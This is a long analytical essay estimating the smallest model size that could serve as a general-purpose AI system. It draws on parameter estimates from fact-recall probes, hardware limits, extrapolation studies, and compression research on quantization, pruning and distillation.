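Dropping the penalty for wrong answers makes the method less reliable for Claude models, which often decline to answer when they are unsure, because a refusal then scores the same as a wrong guess. The revised method puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of its estimate for the older Opus 4.6 in the same non-thinking mode. Li attributes the drop to refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. A penalty of two points would raise the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lower the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which tends to guess rather than decline, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The method can therefore place a leading closed model somewhere between one and fifteen trillion parameters, but not much more precisely.

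Two of Li's other findings held up when his critics tested them. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts knowledge better than the active count. Newer open models are no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores for models of a given size have risen by about two percentage points a month.

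For a top-down estimate, this means that Li's questions measure the part of a model that a general-purpose system could most easily do without. Few capable people know where Tadekho Hill is. If GPT-5.5 does have the 4.7 trillion parameters estimated from these questions, the results also suggest that many of those parameters store facts no single person would need.

### How much a parameter can store

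The method assumes that a parameter has a limited capacity for facts. Li relies on two measurements of this capacity. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, after separating what a model had memorised from the general patterns it had learned. Benjamin and Lawrence add that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a lower capacity of 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models.

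For example, if a town could have been founded in any of 500 years, specifying the right year takes about 9 bits, which is the capacity of roughly three to five parameters.

These figures support Li's general idea, but his estimates do not follow from them. At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions would fit into about 6,000 parameters. His estimates of trillions of parameters depend on the fitted line, and therefore on the assumption that closed models learned from similar data in a similar way. A small model trained heavily on databases like Wikidata would look large.

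The capacity figures are more useful for comparing a model with a person. A trillion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes of facts. That is at least 200 times the 10 billion bits that Smith estimated a person remembers, which would fit in 3 to 5 billion parameters. Real models may not reach this capacity, because a fact must appear many times in training before a model stores it reliably. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all of Wikidata.

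### What the hardware allows

A forecast posted online in 2026 takes a different approach and works out how large a model a company could afford to train and run. It assumes that the biggest training runs behind the models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, the forecaster estimates that the best use of the budget is about 120 tokens per active parameter:

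active parameters = √(1.3 × 10^27 ÷ (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.3 trillion

The total is eight times that, or about 10 trillion parameters.

The next step is to check whether such a model could answer customers quickly enough. The chips have to read the weights from memory to write each token, and the delays add up if the model is spread over several racks in sequence. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of memory. Half can hold weights, and the rest is for the working memory of the conversations in progress. Two racks in sequence are still fast enough, which allows about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. A model with 10 trillion parameters would fit into one rack.

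Ten trillion is about twice Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 and well within his range. His range is so wide that the agreement only weakly supports either figure. The hardware calculation also describes what a company could sensibly build, and it may have built something smaller to save money.

The forecast puts the largest models at 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031, as chips improve and developers, short of new text, enlarge their models instead. A top-down estimate that started from the largest model of 2028 would be 24 times as high as one that started from the largest model of 2026, although the difficulty of thinking would not have changed. Estimates should therefore start from the smallest model that has the required abilities.

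### Whether current systems are already general-purpose

If one existing model is general-purpose, its size is an upper bound on the minimum size for such a system, and the estimate needs no upward correction. The case that some models now qualify rests on the length and variety of the tasks they can finish. The research group METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates that open models are about four months behind on this measure. By the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was no longer among the newest models. The same models also translate, explain chemistry and draft contracts without separate training for each request, and a person who could do a day's work in so many fields would be considered more than capable.

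The first objection is that succeeding at half of day-long tasks is not enough, because a worker who failed at the other half would need close supervision. Software also suits these models unusually well, because they can check their code by running it, and most office work has no such check. Good results in one kind of task do not guarantee good results in another. The Decoder reports that Trinity-Large-Thinking came within two points of Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of carrying out tasks with software tools, 91.9 against 93.3, but was 13 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

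*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the 2022 essay that suggested 10 to 100 trillion parameters, observes that an employer does not want to simulate a worker's first day over and over again. Employees learn on the job, remembering last week's mistakes and last year's customers. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is a year old and does not cover newer models, but a longer context or a folder of notes is not obviously equivalent to learning.

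Whether current systems are capable enough to provide an upper bound depends on what counts as a task. For work that someone could explain in a few pages and finish in a day, the best models of autumn 2026 come close enough to the definition that their size is a reasonable provisional upper bound. The evidence is much weaker for jobs that take months to learn.

If Kimi K3 qualifies as a general-purpose AI system, the minimum size is at most 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. If only a closed model qualifies, the upper bound is as uncertain as that model's size. GPT-5.5 Pro has the largest estimate in Li's main list, with a range of 1.7 to 17 trillion parameters. An estimator who thinks none of these models qualifies has to decide how much larger a qualifying system would be.

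### Two attempts to extrapolate upward

*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* estimates the size of a system that could replace an above-average worker in many remote jobs. It assumes for the sake of argument that a larger version of 2022's models would be enough. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

Part of the essay's evidence comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks on which 0 is roughly the score for guessing and 100 is an expert's score. On one group of tests, models with between 10^8 and 10^11 parameters gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from a score of 20 to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases, from 10^11 parameters to 10^26. But Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about half a trillion parameters, were improving faster than this.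 The essay quotes a rough estimate by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would give expert performance on 80% of the tasks. It concludes that solving the whole benchmark would take a model at least ten times PaLM's size.

The essay gives a higher range for general work because small error rates add up over a long task. Raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts its errors by a factor of five, and according to the essay, the model would probably have to grow by more than that factor. If its size had to grow with the square of the improvement, for example, the model would have to be 25 times as large.

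The essay also predicted that long contexts would require much more computation and memory. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. In the standard design of the time, a context 100 times as long would take 10,000 times the computation and memory, though the essay notes that the number of learned parameters need not grow and that more efficient designs were in development. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3, with 16 times the parameters. Developers have also improved reliability by letting models reason at length before they answer, which takes more time but doesn't increase the size of the file. Both developments suggest that 10 to 100 trillion was too high for what has been achieved so far, although they don't show that it was too high for everything the estimate was meant to cover.

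Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate a size of 10^26 parameters in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*. In their test, a system keeps trying until it finds the right answer, and they count the failures. To reach the highest level, Autonomous, the average number of failures and its variance must both be finite.

Whether a system meets the standard depends on its worst cases. Suppose the chance of needing more than *n* attempts falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*a*. The average number of attempts is then finite only if *a* is greater than 1, and the variance only if *a* is greater than 2. A system could solve 99% of problems at the first attempt and still miss the standard if it would keep failing almost indefinitely on some of the remaining 1%.

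Zhan and colleagues found that performance improved by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in model size. They extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need 10^26 parameters to reach the Autonomous threshold for general language tasks. By their calculation, loading such a model would take 5 × 10^15 Nvidia H100 chips, and hardware would need 70 years of progress at the historical rate to support it.

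The arithmetic may be right, but the line extends about fourteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest models of the time. The result is also hard to reconcile with the human brain, which has at most about 10^15 synapses. Either people meet the Autonomous standard, in which case a system a hundred billion times smaller than 10^26 is enough, or the standard is stricter than being general-purpose. Zhan and colleagues think current models imitate answers without grasping how a task works. They offer the number as a sign of how expensive it would be to make up for that by size alone, and do not claim that intelligence has to be this large.

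| Source of the estimate | Assumption that decides it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein, quoted in the 2022 essay | expert level on 80% of BIG-bench tasks is near | 1 to 10 trillion |
| *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* | reliable work needs far more than good test scores | 10 to 100 trillion |
| The slow BIG-bench trend, taken literally | 4 points per tenfold increase, indefinitely | about 10^26 |
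| Zhan and colleagues | a steady trend continues up to a very strict threshold | 10^26 |

The first two rows differ from the last two by at least twelve orders of magnitude, far more than any disagreement about the size of an existing model. A straight line on a logarithmic scale summarizes models fairly well within the tested range. Far outside that range, a small change in the line's slope changes the estimate by more than all the other uncertainties combined.

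### Why the results can still be too low

A top-down estimate is usually too high, but it can leave out parts of the system. A chatbot's parameter count, for example, covers only its main model, while the service customers use may also include a search engine, a program that runs code, and other models that check the answers. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* likewise says that its own range covers only the core of a system that could replace a worker.

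Working memory can be as large as the model. The hardware forecast reserves half of each rack's memory for it, so a service with 5 terabytes of weights might take up 10 terabytes, counting everything it holds while running. Much of that working memory is there to serve many customers at once, so a system for a single user would need far less.

The missing ability to remember could add a little or a lot to a system's size, depending on the method. The essay mentions Claude Fredericks, possibly the most prolific diarist in history, who left about 65,000 pages. At 500 words a page, that is roughly 200 megabytes of plain text, which is negligible next to a terabyte. But it is also about 44 million tokens, far more than Kimi K3 can process at once. A system that looked up old entries when it needed them would hardly grow. One that had to keep the whole diary in context might need more memory for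 it than for its weights. Nobody yet knows which approach would be enough to do the work of a capable person.

### The length of the code

The same exercise gives a very different result for source code. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in about 600 lines of Python. At 40 bytes a line, that is about 24 kilobytes. But those lines call PyTorch, a large library for neural networks, which relies on other software. In Yang and Seo's question-answering program, the supporting software took up 1.4 gigabytes, nearly 60,000 times the size of Karpathy's code.

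The software needed for the task is larger than the script, which does nothing without its libraries, but smaller than the full installation, of which the script uses only a fraction. Karpathy also wrote llm.c, which gives a better estimate. Its simplest version trains GPT-2 without PyTorch in about 1,000 lines of C, or some 40 kilobytes, not counting the compiler and the operating system. It runs slowly on an ordinary processor, so much of the software it replaces exists for speed and convenience.

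GPT-2 is a long way from general-purpose, and a large modern model needs more code. When Arcee AI trained the base model for Trinity on 2,048 chips, some experts stopped receiving any work and the model stopped improving. The Decoder traces the failure to a rule that corrected every imbalance by the same amount, regardless of its size. The company replaced the rule and made five other changes to stabilise the training. Fixes like these add to the code, as does coordinating thousands of chips, but each addition is small compared with a gigabyte. A few megabytes would be a reasonable guess for all the code specific to the model, close to the upper end of what Carmack expected.

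The code also needs training data. Trinity's training data included more than 8 trillion tokens of text written by other models. At about 4 bytes per token, that comes to 32 terabytes, or 80 times the size of the finished model at 8 bits per parameter.

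## How far a large model can be shrunk

Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. If it counts as general-purpose, correcting for removable size by a factor of ten gives an estimate of 280 gigabytes, and a factor of a hundred gives 28 gigabytes. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, deleting parameters, or training a small model to imitate the large one. Experiments on these methods give some idea of how large the correction could be.

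### Why the best models are larger than they need to be

Some of a model's parameters help mainly during training. Training changes the parameters in small steps that each slightly reduce the model's errors, and a network with many spare parameters has more ways to reach a good result. After training, the network can work without many of them. Researchers have often shrunk trained networks tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold when they could accept lower accuracy.

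Rare facts also take up room in a model. In a July 2024 remark quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, compared training to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. Models get good enough at this to recite the SHA hashes of common numbers. A SHA hash is a random-looking string that a short program can calculate from any input, so a model that memorises one is using parameters to store something that could be calculated instead.

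Cost also favors larger models. A larger model usually needs less training to reach a given quality, and extra experts add knowledge while hardly increasing the computation per token. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* describes laboratories building ever larger models and deriving smaller ones from them that are cheap and fast enough to serve. Those smaller models only have to fit a certain chip or price, and customers don't pay extra for the smallest possible file.

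### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization rounds every parameter to one of a few allowed values. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, 4 bits allow 16, and 2 bits allow 4. A typical program splits the parameters into groups of 128 and stores a separate scale for each group, so the allowed values can be close together in one group and far apart in another. More careful methods also run sample text through the model and choose the rounded values that change each layer's output the least.

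Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits on 11 benchmarks. In one series, they applied the same rounding method to five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows what percentage of its original score each model kept, after subtracting what it would have got by guessing:

| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
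|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 101 | 71 | 31 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 101 | 81 | 44 | 4 |
| 4 billion | 100 | 95 | 72 | 3 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 96 | 81 | 2 |
| 14 billion | 100 | 98 | 88 | 8 |

Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks the largest model's file by a factor of four, from 28 gigabytes to about 7, and the model loses 2% of its score. The 2.8-terabyte figure for Kimi K3 already assumes 8 bits per parameter, so going to 4 bits would only halve it.

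Larger models tolerate rounding better, partly because the errors grow less as they pass from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier result for Llama 3.1 at 3 bits, in which the average score fell from 73.7 to 59.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version but only from 79.0 to 77.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A trillion-parameter model may do better still at 3 bits, but the models Zhou and colleagues studied themselves were all far smaller.

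The rounding method also matters. At 3 bits, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters kept 39% of its score with simple rounding and 89% with the best of four methods.

At 2 bits, none of the five Qwen3 models kept even a tenth of its score. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* describes the change in more detail, using factual questions. At 4 bits, the right answer may drop from first place but usually stays among the model's top few candidates. At 2 bits, its rank falls into the thousands, and the model produces mostly punctuation marks and common words such as "the". These results are for models rounded after training. A developer can also simulate the rounding during training so that the other parameters adjust to it, but that takes far more computation.

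### Deleting parameters

Pruning sets the least useful parameters to zero, so the file no longer has to store their values. The simplest methods remove the parameters already closest to zero. Better ones estimate how much the model's errors would grow without each parameter.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so most researchers prune it once and don't retrain it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared SparseGPT, which works this way, with their own method, which removes parameters gradually and keeps training the rest. They tested both on Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

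| Parameters removed | SparseGPT, no retraining | Gradual removal with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 26 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 13.5 |
| 99% | no valid result | 19.7 |

Without retraining, LLaMA-2 is badly damaged when 70% of its parameters are removed and useless at 90%. With retraining, it does not suddenly collapse even at 99%. Jang and colleagues describe the results as strong performance, which is fair for a model with a twentieth of its parameters left. But LLaMA-2 was far from general-purpose to begin with, and its perplexity more than doubles at 95%.

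The file also shrinks less than the percentages suggest. Removing 95% of the parameters leaves one in twenty, yet it reduced the memory needed by a factor of only 6.2. A major reason is that the file must record where the remaining parameters belong. Even the most compact code for their positions takes about 0.29 bits per original parameter:

5% × 16 bits + 0.29 bits ≈ 1.09 bits per original parameter, and 16 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 15

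At 16 bits per value, this step could therefore shrink the model by at most a factor of 15, and by less in formats that a chip can read quickly, because those need more space.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are more easily damaged by pruning. *OBC-Prune* (2026) compared four pruning methods, without retraining, on two small DeepSeek reasoning models. The methods gave similar results when removing up to 30% of the parameters, and all of them left accuracy close to zero when removing more than 70%. How much can be removed before performance collapses also varies between models. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), removing half the parameters raised Llama 3's perplexity to 56 with one method and 428 with another, while a Mistral model stayed near 10 with both.

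A pruned model can sometimes still reason even when it scores poorly. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a pruned 7-billion-parameter model mathematics problems that the original could solve. When they removed 60% of the parameters instead of 50%, the share of wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. At 60%, about four in ten unfinished attempts contained the right answer, typically an eighth of the way through. In those attempts, the model kept reasoning after reaching the answer, often in circles, until it hit the token limit.

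Allowing four times as many tokens hardly improved accuracy on a harder set of problems. A small adjustment to the model's internal signals while it ran did help, making it more likely to commit to an answer without any retraining. An estimator who took the score at 60% removal at face value would blame missing parameters for a fault that can be partly repaired. At 70% removal, the model's ability to recognise when to stop had itself weakened.

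### Training a small model on a large one's output

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including good alternatives that the text did not use. Goedecke gives this as one reason small models do so well, since each example carries much more information. If the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities secret, developers can still train the student on text the teacher has generated.

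The developers of the Polish model Bielik made its 7-billion-parameter version by pruning the 11-billion-parameter one, then training the pruned model to imitate the original, a method called distillation. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested both versions on 67 tasks, most of which required several steps with software tools that returned weather data. At 3 bits per parameter, the larger model completed 48 tasks and the smaller one 31. The smaller model thus had just over a third fewer parameters and completed about a third fewer tasks, though the comparison can't separate the effects of pruning and distillation.

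Researchers can measure what a teacher adds by training two identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the original correct answers, as in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025). *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) measured the benefit for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The only statistically significant gains were about 0.2 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported larger gains because it selected results on the test set. This task is much easier than most office work, so a teacher may well matter more for language models.

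Distillation has no single point of collapse, because a developer can choose any size for the student, but the student's size limits what it can learn. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified case mathematically. In that case, the student learns only the knowledge that the training examples reveal and that it is large enough to represent. This helps to explain why examples to which a model assigns low probability can improve a large student without improving a small one.

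A very large teacher can even be a disadvantage. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes experiments where distillation failed because the teacher was too large for the student, and a proposed remedy, placing a medium-sized model between the two. Much of this evidence comes from students trained on the teacher's full probabilities. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), this evidence does not apply directly to students trained only on written reasoning, although researchers have reported the same problem with such students.

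### Losses that ordinary tests miss

A shrunken model can keep its average score and still lose important abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that, at 3 bits, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 94% of its score on common-sense questions but 84% on tests of knowledge. The smallest model kept 55% and 16%, respectively.

Long reasoning suffers more than short answers, because small errors can build up over many steps. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 3 bits with a common method. Its average on three general benchmarks fell only from 63.7 to 60.3, but its score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76.7 to 20. The 3-bit model also reasoned at much greater length. On simple programming problems, it wrote more than ten times as many tokens as the original and solved fewer than half as many problems.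 A 30-billion-parameter model reduced with another method did far better, with almost no change in its reasoning score and 19% more tokens on average.

The extra tokens can cancel out the gain in speed. The small Qwen3 produced each token faster at 4 bits than at 16, but it took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark, compared with 285 at 16 bits. An estimate that counts only bytes would leave out the time the extra tokens take.

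Performance on Prejzner's tasks also fell gradually and then suddenly. The 11-billion-parameter Bielik completed 54 of the 67 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. Two other models, including the smaller Bielik, also had a sharp drop between 3 and 2 bits. In an earlier version of the test, the sharp drop seemed to come between 4 and 3 bits, because the scoring program rejected correct answers when a model had rounded an intermediate result.

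The smaller Bielik also had a weakness that wouldn't show up in a general score. In six tasks, a tool listed nearby cities in an order unrelated to distance, and the model was told to use the first city listed. At 8 bits, the larger model got all six right and the smaller one got none, although the smaller one did fairly well on other tasks with four tool calls.

Shrinking a model is also likely to weaken its performance in less common languages. Prejzner cites work by Marchisio and colleagues, who found that quantization harms performance in other languages more than in English, and most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Human readers noticed more damage than automatic scores showed. In Prejzner's own tests, the gap between Polish and English did not follow the same pattern in all three models.

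Some of these losses matter more than others for a general-purpose system. A capable person may speak one language and know few obscure facts, so a model can lose most of its 160 languages and still qualify, provided it can finish a long piece of work.

### Separating reasoning from facts

Karpathy has proposed going further, with a model that keeps the reasoning but gives up most of the facts. *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes a post in which he calls this a "cognitive core" and suggests a size of a few billion parameters. *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same thing a few weeks earlier, with tools to supply the missing knowledge. Gawronsky, in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, quotes an interview in which Karpathy thought even a billion parameters might be enough in 20 years' time. The model would recognise when it did not know the answer to a factual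 question and look it up.

Karpathy described in 2024 how developers might make small models more capable. Examples of good thinking are "entangled" with facts in training text, so a model can't easily learn one without the other. Large models can help rewrite that text into a better form, and the next generation can then improve it further, until developers have what he calls a "perfect training set". He therefore thinks models must grow before they can shrink. He expected that even GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, would become a strong model by 2024's standards if it were trained on such data, though it might do slightly worse on some tests because it would not retain every chemistry fact.

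The best evidence for a separation is that the two abilities depend so differently on size. Willison (2026) reports that in August 2026 Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which he gives 1.7 trillion. The DeepSeek model is 63 times as large as Qwen 3.8. On the line that Li fitted to his questions about obscure facts, a difference of that size corresponds to about 29 percentage points:

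0.159 × log₁₀(1,700 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.29

Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in recall among Li's open models. Larger models also generally answered more questions correctly on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' knowledge test of 6,000 difficult questions in 42 subjects.

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can make the last two groups smaller, but not the first. The division is a useful way to think about the results, but nobody can sort a real model's parameters into these groups.

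A core that looks things up must also detect when it lacks the information to answer, and this ability seems to depend less on size. Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of small models, had the lowest rate, below 30%. Some models with much more factual knowledge had far higher rates.

The main argument against a very small core is that reasoning may depend on knowledge. Looking things up only helps if the model knows what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model that has never heard of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

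Goedecke adds that people learn to reason from concrete cases and only later apply what they learned more widely. If models learn the same way, removing the cases could remove the skill. He also cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while in a large one it also activated patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts like these, a model may need many parameters to reason well even if the facts are removed.

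The quantization results are compatible with this objection. At 3 bits, Zhou and colleagues' models lost similar amounts of reasoning and knowledge, and much less common sense. But rounding affects every parameter, so two abilities can decline together even if a model stores them separately.

A core with almost no knowledge therefore seems unlikely to do a capable person's work. But the target doesn't require removing that much knowledge, since Smith estimates that a few billion parameters could hold as much as one person remembers. Qwen 3.8's score suggests that a model of 27 billion parameters can get close to much larger ones on general tests, although the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do work that takes weeks.

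### Why savings do not simply multiply

Suppose a developer starts with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which take up 2,000 gigabytes. Distillation produces a student one-fifth the size, pruning removes half of its parameters, and quantization cuts 16 bits to 4. If the savings were independent, they would multiply:

5 × 2 × 4 = 40, and 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 gigabytes

The first problem is that, with half the parameters gone, the file needs one extra bit for each original parameter to mark whether it is still there. With 16-bit values, pruning therefore reduces the average per original parameter from 16 bits to 9, a factor of 1.8. With 4-bit values, the average falls only from 4 bits to 3, a factor of 1.3. The combined saving is then a factor of about 27, and the file takes up 75 gigabytes. The developer could have reached the same size by rounding to 3 bits without pruning.

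The second problem is that the methods may remove the same redundancy. Suppose every paragraph in a text file appears twice. Deleting the duplicates halves the file's size. So does a compression program that replaces each second copy with a short reference to the first. Using both still halves the file, because no duplicates are left for the second method to remove.

The Qwen3 results suggest that something similar happens in models. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter version with the 0.6-billion one reduces the size by a factor of 23. Rounding the large version from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by a factor of 4 and lowers its score by 2%. Doing both would reduce the size by a factor of 93, but the small version loses 29% of its score at 4 bits. To avoid that loss, a developer would have to stop at 8 bits, for a total reduction of 47 times, and the small version is weaker than the large one even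 before rounding.

Measurements of how much a parameter can store point to the same limit. If a full model holds between 2 and 3.6 bits of facts per parameter, then 16 bits per parameter is four to eight times what the facts require. Once quantization removes that surplus, pruning must start to discard facts. This may partly explain why models break down between 3 and 2 bits per parameter, but the tested models were not necessarily full, and they lost other abilities at the same time.

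Losses can also compound across steps. If each of three steps keeps 95% of the score, and the losses are independent, the model keeps about 86% of its original score. That figure is reliable only if someone tests the final model.

Rounding the parameters of a large model stored at 8 bits each to fewer bits should roughly halve its size with little loss, and pruning saves little more unless the developer retrains the model. A correction by a factor of ten or more requires a smaller model that lacks most of the large one's facts. The gap between Qwen 3.8 and much larger competing models suggests correction factors of roughly 30 to 60, but only for the abilities that the index tests.

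### Whether small models need large ones first

One objection to all these corrections is that developers may have to train a large model first, then use it to prepare the small model's training data or act as its teacher. Karpathy's account implies this. Biology may offer a parallel, since some viruses have extremely compact genomes that evolution may have reached only through longer, more wasteful ones.

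The objection does not affect the minimum sufficient size, because a student model runs without its teacher and a pruned model runs without the deleted parameters.

It's also unclear how necessary the large model is. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence's discussion of Li's work, one commenter argues that a small model trained for long enough on ordinary text should store about as many facts as a distilled one of the same size, because both have the same capacity. Others add that using the large model as a teacher mainly makes training more efficient, by giving the student more information per example. Nobody in the discussion tested this on language models, though Yaşar's tiny gains for image networks are consistent with it. If it is right, a developer without a teacher could reach the same size by spending more on training.

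It may be harder to improve a small model's reasoning just by training it longer on ordinary text. Karpathy argues that such text contains too few clean examples of thinking, and that people would need large models to help produce them. But they would only need to do this once, because another developer could then use the resulting text to train a small model without running a large one.

The objection therefore matters most for forecasts of the first general-purpose system. A company planning to build it should budget for a model close in size to today's largest, even if a version one-fiftieth the size turns out to be enough a year later.

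## How much smaller solutions became after a task was first solved

Nobody can yet directly check an estimate of the minimum sufficient size, but an estimator can test both methods on narrower tasks that machines can already do. A top-down estimate would have started from the first system to succeed at the task, and a bottom-up estimate from the smallest system that could do part of it at the time. Comparing each estimate with the smallest system since known to succeed shows roughly how wrong it would have been.

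### A broad exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics, on which guessing scores 25%. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60% in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed 60% with 3.8 billion parameters, a 142-fold reduction.

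That comparison starts from too large a model. Days before Google published PaLM, DeepMind reported a score of 67.5% for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini is 18 times smaller than Chinchilla. In September 2024, Alibaba reported 60.9% for a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is 47 times smaller than Chinchilla. An even smaller model may have passed 60% since.

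A bottom-up estimate made at the end of 2022 could have started from Google's Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters and scored 52%. Flan-T5-XL used its parameters inefficiently, so a network half its size was enough to score 60%, but the natural guess at the time would have been a somewhat larger one.

The small models did not match the large ones in everything. On Li's questions about obscure facts, his fitted line puts the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 27 percentage points below that of a model with 70 billion. MMLU tests textbook knowledge, which takes up much less space than obscure facts do.

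### Photographs and chess

In 2012 a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin. Its 60 million parameters took up 240 megabytes. Four years later Iandola and colleagues matched its accuracy with SqueezeNet, whose better design reduced the size by a factor of 50, to 4.8 megabytes. Pruning the network and storing its parameters at lower precision reduced the size by another factor of 10, to 0.47 megabytes, making it 510 times smaller than AlexNet.

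In 2012, the obvious small system to start from was LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits. It had about 60,000 parameters, or 240 kilobytes. The compressed SqueezeNet has twenty times as many parameters but is only twice the size of LeNet-5.

Chess programs are harder to compare in bytes. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had much of its chess knowledge built into 480 special chips, so the size of its software leaves out much of the system. Computation is easier to compare. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 per second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a result at the level of a world champion. Better software had reduced the number of positions examined per second about 10,000-fold in twelve years.

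David Horne's *1K ZX Chess* from the early 1980s fitted into 672 bytes of memory on a home computer. It played badly and left out castling and a few other rules. In 2024 Google and the international chess federation, FIDE, opened a contest for programs of at most 64 kibibytes, compressed, running in 5 mebibytes of memory. The contest ranked the entries only against each other, but the leading ones probably play better than any person, since a modern processor searches much faster than a 2009 phone. If so, the correction for missing abilities from Horne's program to a champion was a factor of at most about 98, the ratio of 64 kibibytes to 672 bytes.

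### The densing law

These cases each follow one test. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked for a general rate at which language models shrink. They define a model's capability density as a ratio:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

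Most of the reference models are hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues trained small networks of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that estimates how well a network of any size would predict the correct answers to test questions. They fitted a second curve to stronger existing models to convert that estimate into a test score. By using both curves in reverse, they can take a model's score and calculate the size of the reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, that would get the same score.

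They applied this to 29 open models and five tests covering knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. For the version published in a *Nature* journal in 2025, the team used 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh each year.

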